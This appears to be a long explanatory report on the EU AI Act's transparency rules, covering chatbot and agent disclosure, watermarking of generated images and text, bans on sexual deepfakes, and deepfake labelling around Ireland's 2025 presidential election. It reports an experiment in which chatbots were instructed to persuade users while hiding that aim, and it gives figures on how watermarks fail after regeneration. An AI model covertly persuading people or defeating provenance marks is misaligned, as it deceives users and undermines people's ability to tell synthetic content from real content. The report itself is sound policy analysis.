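An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as phoning a restaurant to book a table. The European Commission expects the agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is calling. The restaurant's employee did not choose to use AI, and may need to know who is responsible for the booking if nobody turns up.

Unlike a chatbot's provider, an agent's provider often cannot predict whether a particular task will involve contact with a human. In that case, the provider must design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent must also identify itself to its own user at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

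The Act does not mention agents, as the law firm William Fry notes in *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, its commentary on the draft Guidelines. In the firm's reading, the Commission extended disclosure from cases where interaction is certain to cases where it is plausible. That extension fits the purpose of Article 50(1), since a provider could otherwise avoid the duty by claiming not to know whom its agent would call. The requirement to name the person behind the agent has a weaker basis in the Act, which requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. Because the Guidelines are non-binding, a court could accept the extension to plausible interactions but reject the naming requirement.

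### Police chatbots and undercover systems

If a police force has a chatbot on its website for reporting burglaries, it must tell users that the chatbot is an AI. An AI system that poses as a buyer in an online drug market is exempt from disclosure if the law authorises its use for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime and includes safeguards for other people's rights. Disclosure would defeat an undercover operation, but it hardly hinders the police when a victim comes to them.

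The exception depends on the purpose of the system and can cover public authorities other than the police. It does not cover a bank's hotline for reporting fraud or a virtual assistant that takes witness statements, both of which the European Commission lists among the systems that must come with a notice that they are AI. If the police use one system for both undercover work and general enquiries, people who make general enquiries must still get the notice.

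### When the machine is obvious

A provider does not have to give notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. This test comes from EU consumer law, which uses an "average consumer" to judge whether a trader has misled people. The provider identifies everyone reasonably likely to use the system, including people outside its target market. It then considers how much an average member of that group would know and notice in the circumstances.

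A code-review chatbot available only to professional developers is exempt from the notice requirement, because developers do not expect a human to answer and can easily recognise generated suggestions. If the provider opens the same tool to the public, it loses the exemption, since the audience may now include children and people who know little about AI. The retailer's chatbot needs a notice for the same reason, and the European Commission specifically lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that need one.

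The Commission reads the exception narrowly because it takes away people's right to a clear notice. It distinguishes between knowing that chatbots exist and recognising one, which is becoming harder as systems write and speak more like humans. The exception should apply only where there is "almost no doubt left".

Survey evidence supports this caution for customer service. *RealityTest* surveyed a representative sample of 503 people in the UK, and 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Customer service accounted for about 90% of the experiences they reported. But in a different setting, described below, 98–99% of participants recognised a chatbot whether or not it carried a label. A notice can inform only people who do not already know they are dealing with an AI, and their number varies greatly between uses.

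### Whether knowing changes trust

Recital 132 bases the notice on the risk of impersonation or deception. In its Guidelines, the European Commission also expects the notice to curb misplaced trust and over-reliance. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 only partly support that expectation.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the closest test. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and to conceal that aim. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent AI label before and during the conversation, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for.

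Without disclosure, participants moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. With the AI label they moved almost the same amount, 13.1 points. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it correctly, so they had not overlooked it. Nearly everyone in the unlabelled group had also realised they were talking to an AI, so the label gave participants no new information. Disclosing the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points.

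The experiment therefore shows that people can know they are talking to a machine and still be open to its influence, but not that a label is useless to someone who believes a human is answering. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) suggests that information about a chatbot's slant also matters, since participants who received it found the model less persuasive. Article 50(1) does not require this kind of information, so if the retailer instructs its chatbot to steer customers towards expensive brands, the notice does not have to mention it.

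Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose that the AI notice also disclose intent, following the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors. They acknowledge that the effect might fade as people get used to such notices, and that an operator could misstate its purpose. They also chose issues on which earlier participants had been relatively easy to persuade.

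Two other experiments varied whether people thought they were talking to a human. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot talk with 955 participants and argue against a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief that each of them held. They introduced the chatbot to some as an AI and to others as an "expert". Both groups lost similar amounts of confidence in their beliefs. The comparison is imperfect because only 45% of those who met the "expert" clearly described it as human, while 21% suspected an AI. But excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

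Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, studied 554 people in the US and UK with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Participants who debated a chatbot they knew to be an AI lost about 7 percentage points of confidence in a conspiracy belief. Those who thought the chatbot was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker lost about 13 points. The researchers had expected the AI label to make the chatbot more persuasive, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral.

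The two results may differ because of the health topic, or because people grew warier of AI between the studies. Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained may have been more trusting. If their finding holds more widely, a notice reduces a chatbot's influence, at least on sensitive subjects. But in their study it weakened accurate arguments against false beliefs. People can't tell from an AI notice whether a particular answer is right, so the notice can lower their trust in good advice as well as bad.

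People seem to need more than being told that an advisor is a machine to adjust their trust to the quality of its advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which people answered difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor. In most of the experiments, the advisor was an AI assistant, and participants knew this. Some assistants consistently argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, which the researchers did not find to be a meaningful difference.

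In the fourth experiment, AI advisors persuaded people more often than human ones did, 83% versus 65%. The AI and the humans wrote their own arguments, so the gap may reflect better arguments as much as greater trust in machines. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that people become cautious once they know they are dealing with an AI. The first experiment used psychology students and puzzles with definite answers, so the percentages may not apply to shoppers.

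Like the participants without feedback, a customer who asks the retailer's chatbot about a return deadline usually isn't told whether the answer is right. If it is wrong, the customer may find out only when the shop refuses the refund. The notice might prompt a cautious customer to check the returns policy, but these experiments give little reason to expect most people to do so.

### What disclosure costs

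Companies have long worried that people will refuse a useful service once they know a machine provides it. The best-known evidence is *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from a chatbot or a human. Without disclosure, the chatbot sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Purchases fell by more than 79.7% when it said it was a machine before the conversation. Disclosing this later in the call reduced the loss, but Article 50(5) now rules out that delay in the EU by requiring the notice no later than the first interaction.

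That experiment predates today's chatbots and involved highly structured calls that customers had not requested. In a more recent field experiment with 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller loss, with disclosure reducing drivers' response rate by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech offset some of that loss. A provider in the EU could combine a clear notice with a human-like voice, but the voice might make people less aware that they are talking to a machine.

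Some of the value of a service can depend on who seems to provide it. Earlier research summarised in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* found that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. Yet when the researchers labelled AI and human replies accurately, people felt equally heard by both, because the AI's replies were better to begin with. For messages to patients, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found only a small loss: 78% of respondents were satisfied when the message disclosed AI authorship, against 81% when it disclosed nothing. (If a clinician properly reviews and sends such a message, Article 50(1) does not apply.)

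*Chatbots in Disguise* describes two laboratory experiments on complaints to a food delivery platform, in which participants dealt with a chatbot, a ChatGPT-based agent, a human or an agent of undisclosed identity. Participants were less satisfied and behaved more strategically only when they did not know what they were dealing with. Handling complaints is closer to the retailer's situation than a cold call is, and the results suggest that telling customers they are dealing with a chatbot need not hurt a complaints service.

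*Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (2024), an essay on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, argues for disclosure on the basis of autonomy rather than better decisions or higher satisfaction. It compares the user of an undisclosed chatbot to someone who wants to go to Oxford but mistakenly boards a train to Cambridge. The traveller's false belief leads them to act against their own intention, which reduces their autonomy. The essay also draws a parallel with informed consent in medicine, where patients depend on a more powerful party for facts they cannot reasonably discover themselves.

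On this view, the lost sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment strengthen the case for disclosure. If most buyers would have declined had they known they were talking to a machine, the seller profited from keeping a relevant fact from them. Their dislike of chatbots may have been unfair, but that would not justify hiding the machine, just as a doctor may not hide a fact from patients because they might irrationally refuse treatment. Disclosure did have a drawback in the vaccine experiment, where people who knew the truth about their debating partner lost less confidence in a false belief.

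The duty is also more limited than its parallel in medicine. A patient who learns the facts can refuse the treatment, and may be able to choose another. Article 50(1) does not require the retailer to offer a human alternative, so a customer who does not want to discuss a refund with a machine may have nobody else to ask.

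## An image generator whose output must be marked

A company offers an image app to the public in the EU. A user asks it for a photograph of a flooded railway station, and it produces a convincing picture of flooding at a real station that is actually dry. Article 50(2) requires the company, as the app's provider, to make sure the picture carries a machine-readable mark that people can detect. If the user posts the picture as a joke, nobody has to add a visible label, so the mark is the only protection the AI Act gives people who see the picture.

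The app must mark a picture whether or not it misleads anyone. This covers a cartoon dragon as well as the flood, and also a genuine photograph that the app has substantially altered. A provider cannot know where a picture will end up, which is a good reason to mark everything at the source.

### Metadata and watermarks

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, providers put two layers of marking in images, audio and video that can circulate online.

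One layer is metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture, such as the date a camera records. The app records in the metadata that AI generated the picture, adds the time and signs the entry with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if the entry has been changed since. The Code does not name a product, but the press technology body IPTC concludes that only C2PA, a standard backed by news organisations, AI developers and social media platforms, fits the description. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reproduces IPTC's analysis.

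The other layer is an imperceptible watermark. The app changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that matching software can recognise. To watermark text, the generator slightly favours some words over others, and the software looks for that bias. Text that people copy and paste cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) needs no watermark.

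Signed metadata and a watermark each make up for a weakness in the other. A valid signature is strong evidence, but a user can delete the metadata before posting. As *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out, a checker could deter this only by treating missing metadata as suspicious, and then honest photographers would need signed metadata too. A watermark stays in the picture when the metadata is deleted, but the software that detects it can make errors.

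### From upload to detection

When the user uploads the flood picture, its metadata will probably disappear. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that social media platforms routinely strip metadata. The watermark should survive the upload. The same survey reports that SynthID-Image, Google's watermark for pictures, has a robustness of more than 99% after common edits.

If someone then uses a video generator to make the water in the picture move, the watermark may no longer be detectable. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of recent tests, reports that software detected VINE-R, one of the more robust watermarks, in only 36.3% of cases after such a conversion. When AI redrew a picture instead of animating it, detection rates were 56–63% for a watermark called WAM and 85–90% for PECCAVI, which concentrates the mark in the parts of an image that change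 least. Better design helps, though VINE-R's robustness already comes with some loss of picture quality.

The loss matters less if the video tool's provider also complies with Article 50(2), because the new video then carries its own mark. It matters most if that provider ignores the Act.

A fact-checker wants to know whether the station really flooded. She cannot see the watermark and needs matching software to find it. The European Commission therefore writes in paragraph 70 of its Guidelines that a provider who marks output without making the mark detectable does not comply.

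The European Commission interprets "first exposure" in Article 50(5), when applied to marks, as the moment when someone decides to check a picture and opens the detection tool. A commuter who believes the flood picture and stays at home never reaches that moment. The mark can help him only if the platform chooses to read it and show him a label. YouTube already uses C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks to add labels automatically, according to PPC Land (2026).

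The fact-checker also does not know which app made the picture, and IPTC (2026) notes that people currently have to try each provider's detector in turn. If none finds a mark, the picture may still be fake. Marking offers no protection against generators whose makers don't take part, as *VendorBench-100* (2026) stresses, or against unmarked material already in circulation.

### Four requirements and the limit of feasibility

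Article 50(2) requires the technical solution to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, without defining the words. The European Commission gives them these meanings:

- *Effective*: the solution detects the provider's marks and so lets people tell its AI output from other content.
- *Reliable*: it does this accurately under normal conditions, across everything the system generates.
- *Robust*: it still does so after common alterations, such as cropping, and after deliberate attacks.
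- *Interoperable*: it works together with other providers' solutions, whichever marking technique each of them uses.

Reliability means few false alarms as well as few missed marks. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) illustrates this with one million documents, of which 1,000 carry a watermark. A detector that finds 90% of the marked documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others produces 900 correct flags and 999 false alarms, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If watermarks were more common, appearing in one document in ten, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be right.

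Text is harder to mark robustly than images. *Watermarking* (2026) used clean output from the generator to set a detector to miss about 10% of marked texts. With the same settings, the detector missed between 80% and 99.8% on text found in the wild. A detector that could abstain kept such errors within the intended limit, but it often abstained. It confirmed the watermark in 87.7% of unaltered marked texts and in 3.3% when the substitution rate reached 40%. The Code's drafters seem to have expected such problems, since providers may limit access to text detectors to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers.

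Providers must meet the four requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission interprets feasibility as an objective standard that depends on what available technology can do, not on one company's budget. Providers don't have to use experimental techniques, but they must update their solutions as accepted practice improves. If the flood picture loses its mark when it is converted to video, the app's provider is not in breach for that reason as long as no available watermark reliably survives the conversion. The provider could be in breach later if a better watermark becomes standard and it still uses the old one.

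### What the Code adds

The Code turns these requirements into practical commitments. Besides the two layers of marking, a provider that signs it must:

- offer a free detection tool, open to the public if the public may see the content;
- delete files that people upload for checking as soon as the check is done;
- preserve existing metadata, where feasible, when its system transforms a file;
- forbid users, in its terms, to remove metadata marks intentionally, and refrain from marketing tools for removing marks;
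- make its detector work with those of other providers by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared detector or a public signpost in each file that shows which detector to use.

Smaller companies and open-source developers get some concessions. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users of its detector if the detector is expensive to run, but it may not charge authorities, media or researchers. An open-source developer only has to advise users not to remove marks. Forensic detection, in which software looks for traces of AI in unmarked files, is optional because the drafters did not think it was mature enough.

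The Code appeared on 10 June 2026 (European Commission, 2026). The Commission gave its opinion on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, completed its assessment the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão. Both found the Code adequate for showing compliance with the marking and labelling duties.

Signing the Code does not give a provider a presumption of compliance, although PPC Land described it as a way to obtain one. Recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", and the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing mainly saves effort because, according to the European Commission, providers that do not sign must convince each market surveillance authority that their own measures are adequate.

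By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission's list (2026). They include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is not on the list. Signing is voluntary, so its absence does not show that it breaks the law, but xAI has to justify its marking methods on its own.

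### Lighter duties for lower risks

The European Commission applies the marking duty less strictly where people are unlikely to be deceived, although the Act does not sort generated content into risk levels. Paragraphs 85 to 92 of the Guidelines cover the following cases.

| Output | Marking duty | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures from a public image app | Full duty | None |
| Directions generated by a car's navigation system | Less robust metadata can be enough | The output is mainly instructive and cannot leave the car |
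| Scenes generated live in a video game | May be exempt | Marking is not technically feasible, nobody records or shares the scenes, and players know that AI made them |
| Engineering designs for internal use | None | The output is strictly technical, only a defined group of professionals sees it, and safeguards keep it inside the organisation |
| Red-eye removal or spelling correction | None | The edit does not change the content's meaning, style or intent |

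The exemption for internal designs applies only if all three conditions hold. If the company later puts an AI-generated design drawing in its sales brochure, the exemption no longer applies.

Standard editing is also exempt, because a photograph without red-eye gives viewers the same information about what happened as the original did. The exemption covers minor cropping, reducing noise, blurring faces and even converting black-and-white pictures to colour. A provider must mark the result if its tool swaps a face, changes a person's skin colour or inserts an object that alters what the picture means. Providers must also mark AI paraphrases and summaries of texts, but not AI translations.

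Some of these distinctions are hard for software to apply because they depend on what a change means to viewers. The European Commission lists deleting a background among the exempt edits, but doing so to a photograph of a politician at a trade fair could make the politician appear to be somewhere else. For an app that offers both minor and major edits, it may be safer to mark more than the law requires, though this would label some nearly untouched photographs as AI-altered.

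### Objections from industry and researchers

Google signed the Code in July 2026 but criticised the rules. According to PPC Land, it warned that adding regulatory complexity while the technology is still developing could work against the EU's aims of competitiveness and simplification. It also argued that too many overlapping labels and legal notices would make it harder for people to get the context they need. This second point applies more to visible labels than to marks, which don't burden people who aren't looking for them.

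In March, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Transparency as Architecture*. They argued that nobody had defined the four requirements in a way that engineers could test, and that it was unclear who decides what is technically feasible. They also warned that if a new model is trained on synthetic data and most of the images carry a watermark, it may learn to recognise the watermark instead of what the images show.

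The European Commission's Guidelines define the requirements and describe feasibility as an objective matter, but they do not set an error rate that a detector must achieve. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories can rely on their own documented tests, which authorities may review. Such tests are easy to get wrong. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) warns that a detector whose threshold was set using only 100 unmarked images may not have the 1% false-alarm rate its developers intended.

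The Guidelines exclude from the marking duty any output that passes only between machines and never reaches people. This probably covers many synthetic data sets used for training, though not one that staff inspect by hand. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the final version excludes far more content than the draft did, including translations and source code. The Commission lets providers rely on marks that a model developer or specialist firm has already built, and weigh cost against benefit where a mark would do little to help people recognise AI content. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to adapt.

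The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) objected from the opposite side, wanting files to carry a mandatory record of the tools, models and editing steps used to make them, kept separate from personal data. The final Code only encourages this. The metadata in the flood picture may therefore show that AI generated it, but not which app did or what anyone changed afterwards.

### When a perfect mark does not help

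Suppose another user uploads a colleague's holiday photo and has the app turn it into a realistic nude. Both layers of the mark survive, the platform detects them, and every viewer learns that AI made the picture. The colleague has still lost control over how others see her body, and she has to work with people who have looked at the picture.

The flood picture does harm by misleading people, so a commuter who learns the truth in time can take the train as usual. The nude picture does harm whether or not viewers think it is real. Recital 11 of the amending regulation describes such material as sexual violence and abuse, and lists harm to the victim's dignity, autonomy and private life, as well as lasting psychological harm.

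One picture can harm in both ways. If the colleague's employer believes she posed for it, proof that AI made it could save her job. On request, a signatory's detection tool must provide its result as a digitally signed file, which she could show to the employer. But the mark will not help her find the person responsible. The European Commission states that marking and detection should not process information about a file's creator, to comply with data protection law. A platform that receives a complaint about the picture must judge whether the picture is legal as if it had no label.

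### The bans on sexual images

The Omnibus therefore dealt with the tools themselves through two bans, on non-consensual intimate material and on child sexual abuse material, which have applied since 2 December 2026. The bans cover tools built to produce such material, such as "nudification" apps advertised as undressing people in photographs. They also cover general generators that foreseeably produce it without significant technical modification, if the provider has not installed adequate safeguards.

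The image app would be banned if ordinary users could repeatedly obtain nude pictures of real people without their consent and the company had done too little to prevent it. Recital 12 of the European Union's regulation suggests safeguards, including removing harmful training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and output, and providing channels for reporting abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The company must also respond when people bypass them. A single result that nobody can reproduce would not be a breach.

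The provider must reduce the danger before anyone gets hurt, but an image app does not need a conformity assessment just because it could produce such pictures. The provider chooses its own safeguards, and an authority might not examine them until after a scandal.

Deception still plays a part in the rules, since the ban on non-consensual images covers only realistic ones. According to recital 12, a picture counts as realistic if it shows the person's face or body credibly, even if the scene around them is absurd. The ban would therefore cover a lifelike nude of the colleague on the moon, but not a crude cartoon of her, however humiliating. Lawmakers present this limit as one way of keeping the ban narrow enough to respect freedom of expression.

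The recitals name no particular company or incident as the reason for the bans. Around the start of 2026, while the Omnibus was under negotiation, news organisations reported that people were using Grok on the social network X to digitally undress women and, in some cases, children in photographs. Given the timing, these reports probably added to the pressure for a ban. Grok is a general chatbot, not a dedicated nudification app, which helps explain why lawmakers did not limit the bans to tools built for that purpose. The Omnibus also gave the Commission the power to supervise AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, such as Grok on X.

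Users break the ban only if they are deployers and use the system to make the prohibited material. An advertising agency that used it to make such material from a model's photographs would be covered. Private users are not deployers, so the user who undressed a colleague in a holiday photograph at home may not have breached the AI Act. To have that user punished, the colleague would probably have to rely on criminal law, including the national laws that implement the EU's 2024 directive on violence against women.

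## A deepfake of a candidate before an election

On the night of Tuesday 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a video that looked like a news bulletin from the national broadcaster RTÉ appeared on Facebook. An AI-generated copy of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin said that Catherine Connolly, the candidate leading the polls, had withdrawn. An AI-generated Connolly then said "with great regret" that her campaign was over, and a supporter in an invented crowd called out "No, Catherine". A copy of RTÉ's political correspondent then said that Friday's election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically.

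The first subparagraph of Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes, but it has applied only since August 2026. If it had applied in October 2025, the video would almost certainly have counted as a deepfake, but it is much less certain that anyone would have had to label it.

### How the video spread

The video came from an account called "RTÉ News AI". The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports that it drew almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares in the almost 12 hours before Meta, Facebook's owner, removed it. The Journal's *Convincing AI-generated videos and images are flooding social media* puts the count at 160,000 views, which may include the account's other videos. Copies also reached X, which left them up and said it would label them "manipulated media".

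The account's videos carried a notice on YouTube that they were "synthetic", but not on Facebook, the disinformation researcher Ciarán O'Connor told the broadcaster for RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*. Both companies eventually removed the account for impersonation, despite the notice on YouTube. The video stayed on Facebook overnight, although Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught it "within minutes", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*.

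Some commenters dismissed the video, but others seemed to believe it. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, said in RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake* that he found it so convincing he checked whether other news sites were reporting the withdrawal. Connolly won the election despite the video.

### The four parts of the definition

The European Commission splits the Act's definition of a deepfake into four criteria, all of which the content must meet.

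The content must *resemble* its subject to an appreciable degree, which the deployer judges by comparing distinctive features. The Irish video easily meets this requirement because it copied faces, voices, the studio set and RTÉ's graphics.

A deepfake's subject must be *existing*. Connolly and the two journalists exist, although the crowd and the withdrawal were invented. The Commission also counts anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. A video of a made-up election official announcing that polling stations had closed early would therefore be a deepfake, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not.

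This reading suits the purpose of the rule, because an invented official can mislead voters as well as a real one can. But it stretches the word "existing", and a court could reject it. The difference would have mattered in Ireland, where The Journal found numerous videos of computer-generated women, apparently not modelled on anyone in particular, urging voters to spoil their ballots. A professional who made such a video would probably have to label it under the Guidelines, but perhaps not under a literal reading of the Act.

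The subject must also be a person, object, place, entity or event. This requirement excludes very little because the Commission counts voices, performances and realistic avatars as "persons".

Finally, the content must *falsely appear authentic or truthful*. The deployer's intentions do not matter, so a deployer who meant the video as a joke would not be exempt for that reason. It can be enough that part of the foreseeable audience would be fooled, such as older people or those who know little about AI. The test for chatbots, by contrast, is based on what an average person would notice.

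The account had "AI" in its name and "NOT The Real RTE News!" in its description, but this would be a weak defence for the maker, because many people see a shared video in their feed and never open the account's page. Scannell noticed that the video was AI only when he went back to the Facebook page. The account's name would therefore hardly have been the clear and distinguishable notice that Article 50(5) requires. The account's fake bulletins also had "Veo", the name of an AI video generator, in tiny, semi-transparent letters in one corner, but a viewer who does not know the product would not understand the label.

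Aidan O'Brien, a researcher who analyses deepfakes at Dublin City University, told RTÉ that the video mixed AI-generated scenes with genuine footage. Such a mixture is still a deepfake, but Article 50(4) would not apply if the maker had only cut and rearranged genuine footage by hand, even if the result was misleading.

### Who would have had to label it

If an advertising agency working for a rival candidate had made the video, the agency would be a deployer and would have to label it. The rival's party would also be a deployer if it had decided whether and how to use AI, but not if it had only ordered a campaign video. The party's duty would cover volunteers who made the video on its instructions. Professional campaigns do make such material. In the same week, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted an AI-generated attack on his opponent and deleted it after five minutes, saying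 nobody had approved it.

Under the Guidelines' interpretation of the personal-use exclusion in Article 2(10), a voter who had made the Connolly video for fun would not have had to label it, even if it had reached every household in Ireland.

Someone who earns regular advertising income from a channel of political deepfakes has to label them. An unpaid activist who wants to change the result of an election is harder to classify, because the exclusion in Article 2(10) covers only "purely personal" activity, and campaigning does not obviously qualify. EU data protection law has a similar exception, which the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) did not cover publishing personal data on a public website. The court could read Article 2(10) the same way, which would bring many more political deepfakes under the labelling duty than the Guidelines do.

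Nobody had publicly identified the maker when RTÉ reported on the video. Scannell thought it could be a prankster, someone malicious or a foreign state. O'Brien pointed out that the voices pronounced Irish names correctly, which suggested that the maker knew the country's politics and media well. The Irish Examiner's *Who's behind the Catherine Connolly deepfake video, and why?* suggested that a seller of deepfakes might have made it to demonstrate its product. The duty to label the video would have applied to a seller but not to a prankster, although voters would have seen the same video in either case.

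Article 50(4) would also have bound a foreign operation targeting Irish voters. But the operation would have ignored the duty, and an authority can fine only someone it can identify and reach.

### What the law asks of platforms

Meta and YouTube would not have been deployers of the AI system that made the video. Under the Guidelines, a deployer has authority over an AI system, meaning that it takes responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it uses it. A platform that receives a finished file has made neither decision. Adding a label does not make the platform a deployer either, so platforms need not avoid labelling for fear of becoming one. A platform would become a deployer if it used AI to make its own advertisements.

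Platforms' main duties come from the Digital Services Act, which requires the very largest services to assess systemic risks (Article 34) and mitigate them (Article 35). One possible measure, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to prominently mark images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic and give users an easy way to indicate such content. This applies whatever tool the maker used, so it also covers hand-edited footage, which Article 50(4) does not.

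These duties concern how a platform handles risk in general, so Meta's failure to label one video would not by itself prove a breach, but a pattern of failures might. The European Commission enforces this part of the law, and Ireland's media regulator told the parliamentary committee it would send the Commission its own evaluation of the election.

During the campaign, O'Brien and Culloty's team at the Irish hub of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network that studies disinformation, reported 26 AI-generated items that seemed to break the platforms' own rules (*Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*, 2026). The platforms acted on 13. YouTube acted on eight of nine and TikTok on five of ten, while Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn acted on none of the seven they received. One video appeared on both YouTube and TikTok, and only YouTube labelled it.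 The team found no evidence that any platform looked for and labelled AI content before someone complained.

The sample is small, and the researchers chose what to report. Platforms may also do better now that providers must mark what their generators produce. But X, where copies of the Connolly video stayed up, did not take part in the voluntary reporting system that the researchers used.

### The lighter rule for satire and art

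A deployer who uses a deepfake of a politician in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work must still disclose it, but may do so in any appropriate way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. A satirical video, for example, does not need a banner across the politician's face.

This rule applies only if a work is "evidently" creative or satirical. To judge this, the European Commission looks at the work's style, where it appears and what the audience expects. If viewers could be unsure whether it is satire, the ordinary labelling rule applies. The ordinary rule also applies to a work that is both creative and informative, because the informative side prevails.

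During the Irish campaign, The Journal found a picture of Connolly in Soviet military fatigues, which most viewers would take as mockery of her politics. It also found a 28-second loop of Humphreys passionately kissing a socialist member of parliament, and could not work out the clip's purpose. A professional who made the picture could probably use the lighter rule. Relying on that rule for the clip would be riskier, because it would have to be evident to viewers that the clip was satire, art or fiction.

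The fake bulletin would have had little chance of counting as satire. It imitated a real news programme without exaggeration, on a platform where people also get real news. Liz Carolan, who writes a newsletter on democracy and technology, told RTÉ that a quick look at the page was enough to see that "it's not satire".

Even evident satire must respect other people's rights, including their rights over personal data.

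### The design of the label

Deployers who sign the Code of Practice commit to using the EU's "AI" label or an equivalent, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained*. Companies may design their own label, but the capital letters "AI" must be its most prominent element, as Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* notes. The Code suggests placing the label in the top right corner of images and video. On video, it must appear at the start and after advertising breaks. Audio-only content needs a spoken notice at the start, with reminders in long or live programmes. In user tests, labels with clear text worked better than icons alone.

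The Connolly video would therefore have shown "AI" in a corner of the screen. Viewers would have learned from the label that AI was used to make the video, but not that Connolly was still a candidate. A party could put the same label on a harmless video in which its own candidate's digital double reads the manifesto in Polish. Viewers who saw both would have to work out for themselves which one to distrust.

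A label also has to stay with the content. Deployers may use a platform's own labelling tool to comply while the video is on that platform, but O'Brien and Culloty point out that YouTube's label disappears when someone downloads the video. On 3 October, during the campaign, an X user posted a picture of a crowd marching behind a banner and admitted in the replies that AI had made it. The next day, a Facebook page with 59,000 followers used the picture as proof that a protest had been well attended. Text inside the picture would have been more likely to stay with it than an admission in the replies, although anyone can crop out text in a corner.

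Private users can label their deepfakes voluntarily. The Code encourages providers to make this simple by building an optional visible label into the generator, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

### When the tool itself is high-risk

Whether a system is high-risk under the election entry in Annex III, point 8(b), depends on its intended purpose, and the main evidence of that purpose is the provider's instructions and advertising. A general video generator therefore does not become high-risk merely because someone uses it to fake a candidate's withdrawal.

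Suppose instead that a firm sells political parties a tool that generates a personal video message from the candidate to each voter, and advertises it as a way to win over undecided voters. Voters see the output, and the firm intends it to affect their votes, so the tool is high-risk. If the tool profiles voters to choose each message, the firm cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3). From December 2027, the firm will have to meet the high-risk requirements before selling the tool. For example, it might have to examine whether a party could use the tool to make an opponent appear to say something they never said. A party that used the tool to make deepfakes would still have to label them.

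An agency could also become the provider of a high-risk system without building one, because Article 25 covers anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. An agency that turned a general video generator into a permanent service for persuading voters might qualify. One that used the generator to make a single fake bulletin probably would not, since it would not have changed the tool's purpose. Point 8(b) therefore applies more readily to businesses that persuade voters than to a single fake that appears three days before a vote.

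### What labels do to viewers

People need some help to recognise deepfakes. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which participants had to pick out the one deepfake among five videos. Only 21.6% succeeded, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

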